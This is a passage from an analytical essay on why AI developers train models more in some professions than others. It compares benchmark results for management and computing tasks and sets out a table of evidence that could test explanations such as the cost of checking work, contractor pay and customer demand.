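Some management work would remain hard even if a program could check the results well. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) separates how new a task is from how easily a program can check it, and puts product strategy in the hardest group, tasks that are new and have no such check. A better check reduces the human effort needed, but someone still has to decide what the result should be. For example, a simulated market could score a price, but a manager would still have to decide whether the company should make the product.

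It isn't clear that models are worse at management. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, realistic written tasks from various fields and asked experienced workers in each field to judge the answers. The workers considered 56.0% of the management answers good enough to use without changes, almost the same as the 55.6% in computing and mathematics. The share was lowest in law, at 49.8%, and reached 63.9% in office administration. If the amount of specialised training largely determined these results, computing should have been well ahead.

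But each task supplied all the information the model needed and limited the answer to 700 words. A manager's real work includes finding that information, persuading people and living with the consequences of a decision. In JobBench, where models have to work through files, management was usually the lowest-scoring field. Models may already have learned to write a good memo in pre-training, while teaching them the rest of the job takes many expert hours and feedback is slow. That explanation fits both results, though the tests also differed in their models, tasks and scoring.

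### Data that could separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be how a field's share of training tasks changes after someone invents a cheap way to check its work. If the cost of checking had been the obstacle, developers should start buying tasks in that field soon afterwards, even if customers hadn't yet spent more on AI there. A similar field without a new check would show how much the share would have changed anyway.

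OpenAI's GDPval comes close to such a case. *GDPval* (2025) describes the test as expensive to build and run, particularly because experts grade the results, even though it has only 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations. OpenAI therefore released an experimental automated grader, which it doesn't consider a full substitute for experts. Nvidia shifted toward office work within the following year and measured the result on GDPval. The timing fits the idea that easier checking leads to more training, but interest in office tasks was also growing across the industry, and companies have a reason to compete on a well-known test.

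Other comparisons could test the remaining explanations:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| High hourly rates | Developers order more tasks when contractors' pay falls, although each task takes as long as before |
| Many expert hours | Developers order more tasks when a new tool halves the writing time, with pay and checking unchanged |
| Costly checking | A field's share of tasks rises soon after a cheap check appears, before customers spend more |
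| Customer demand | Customers spend more first, and the share of training tasks rises afterwards |
| Plentiful text | Models remain weak in programming languages with little public code, even when they practise on equally good tests |
| The developers' own expertise | A company trains more on law after hiring lawyers to build tasks, while its competitors don't |
| Liability and privacy | Training increases after a law changes, in the affected profession but not in similar ones |
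| Automating AI research | Developers keep buying research tasks that few of their customers need |

Pay cuts at data vendors could test the first row fairly cleanly. For example, if Mercor passed the saving from its pay cut for video tagging on to Meta, its records could show whether Meta then ordered more. One project wouldn't settle the question, but a vendor with hundreds could compare price changes with later orders in many fields.

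The number of tasks is an imperfect measure, because one management task may take as long to write as 20 short coding tasks. Researchers would also need to know how many expert hours and how much computing went into each field, and how the model scored before and after training. AI companies and vendors have much of this information, but publishing it would show competitors which skills the companies are trying to improve.
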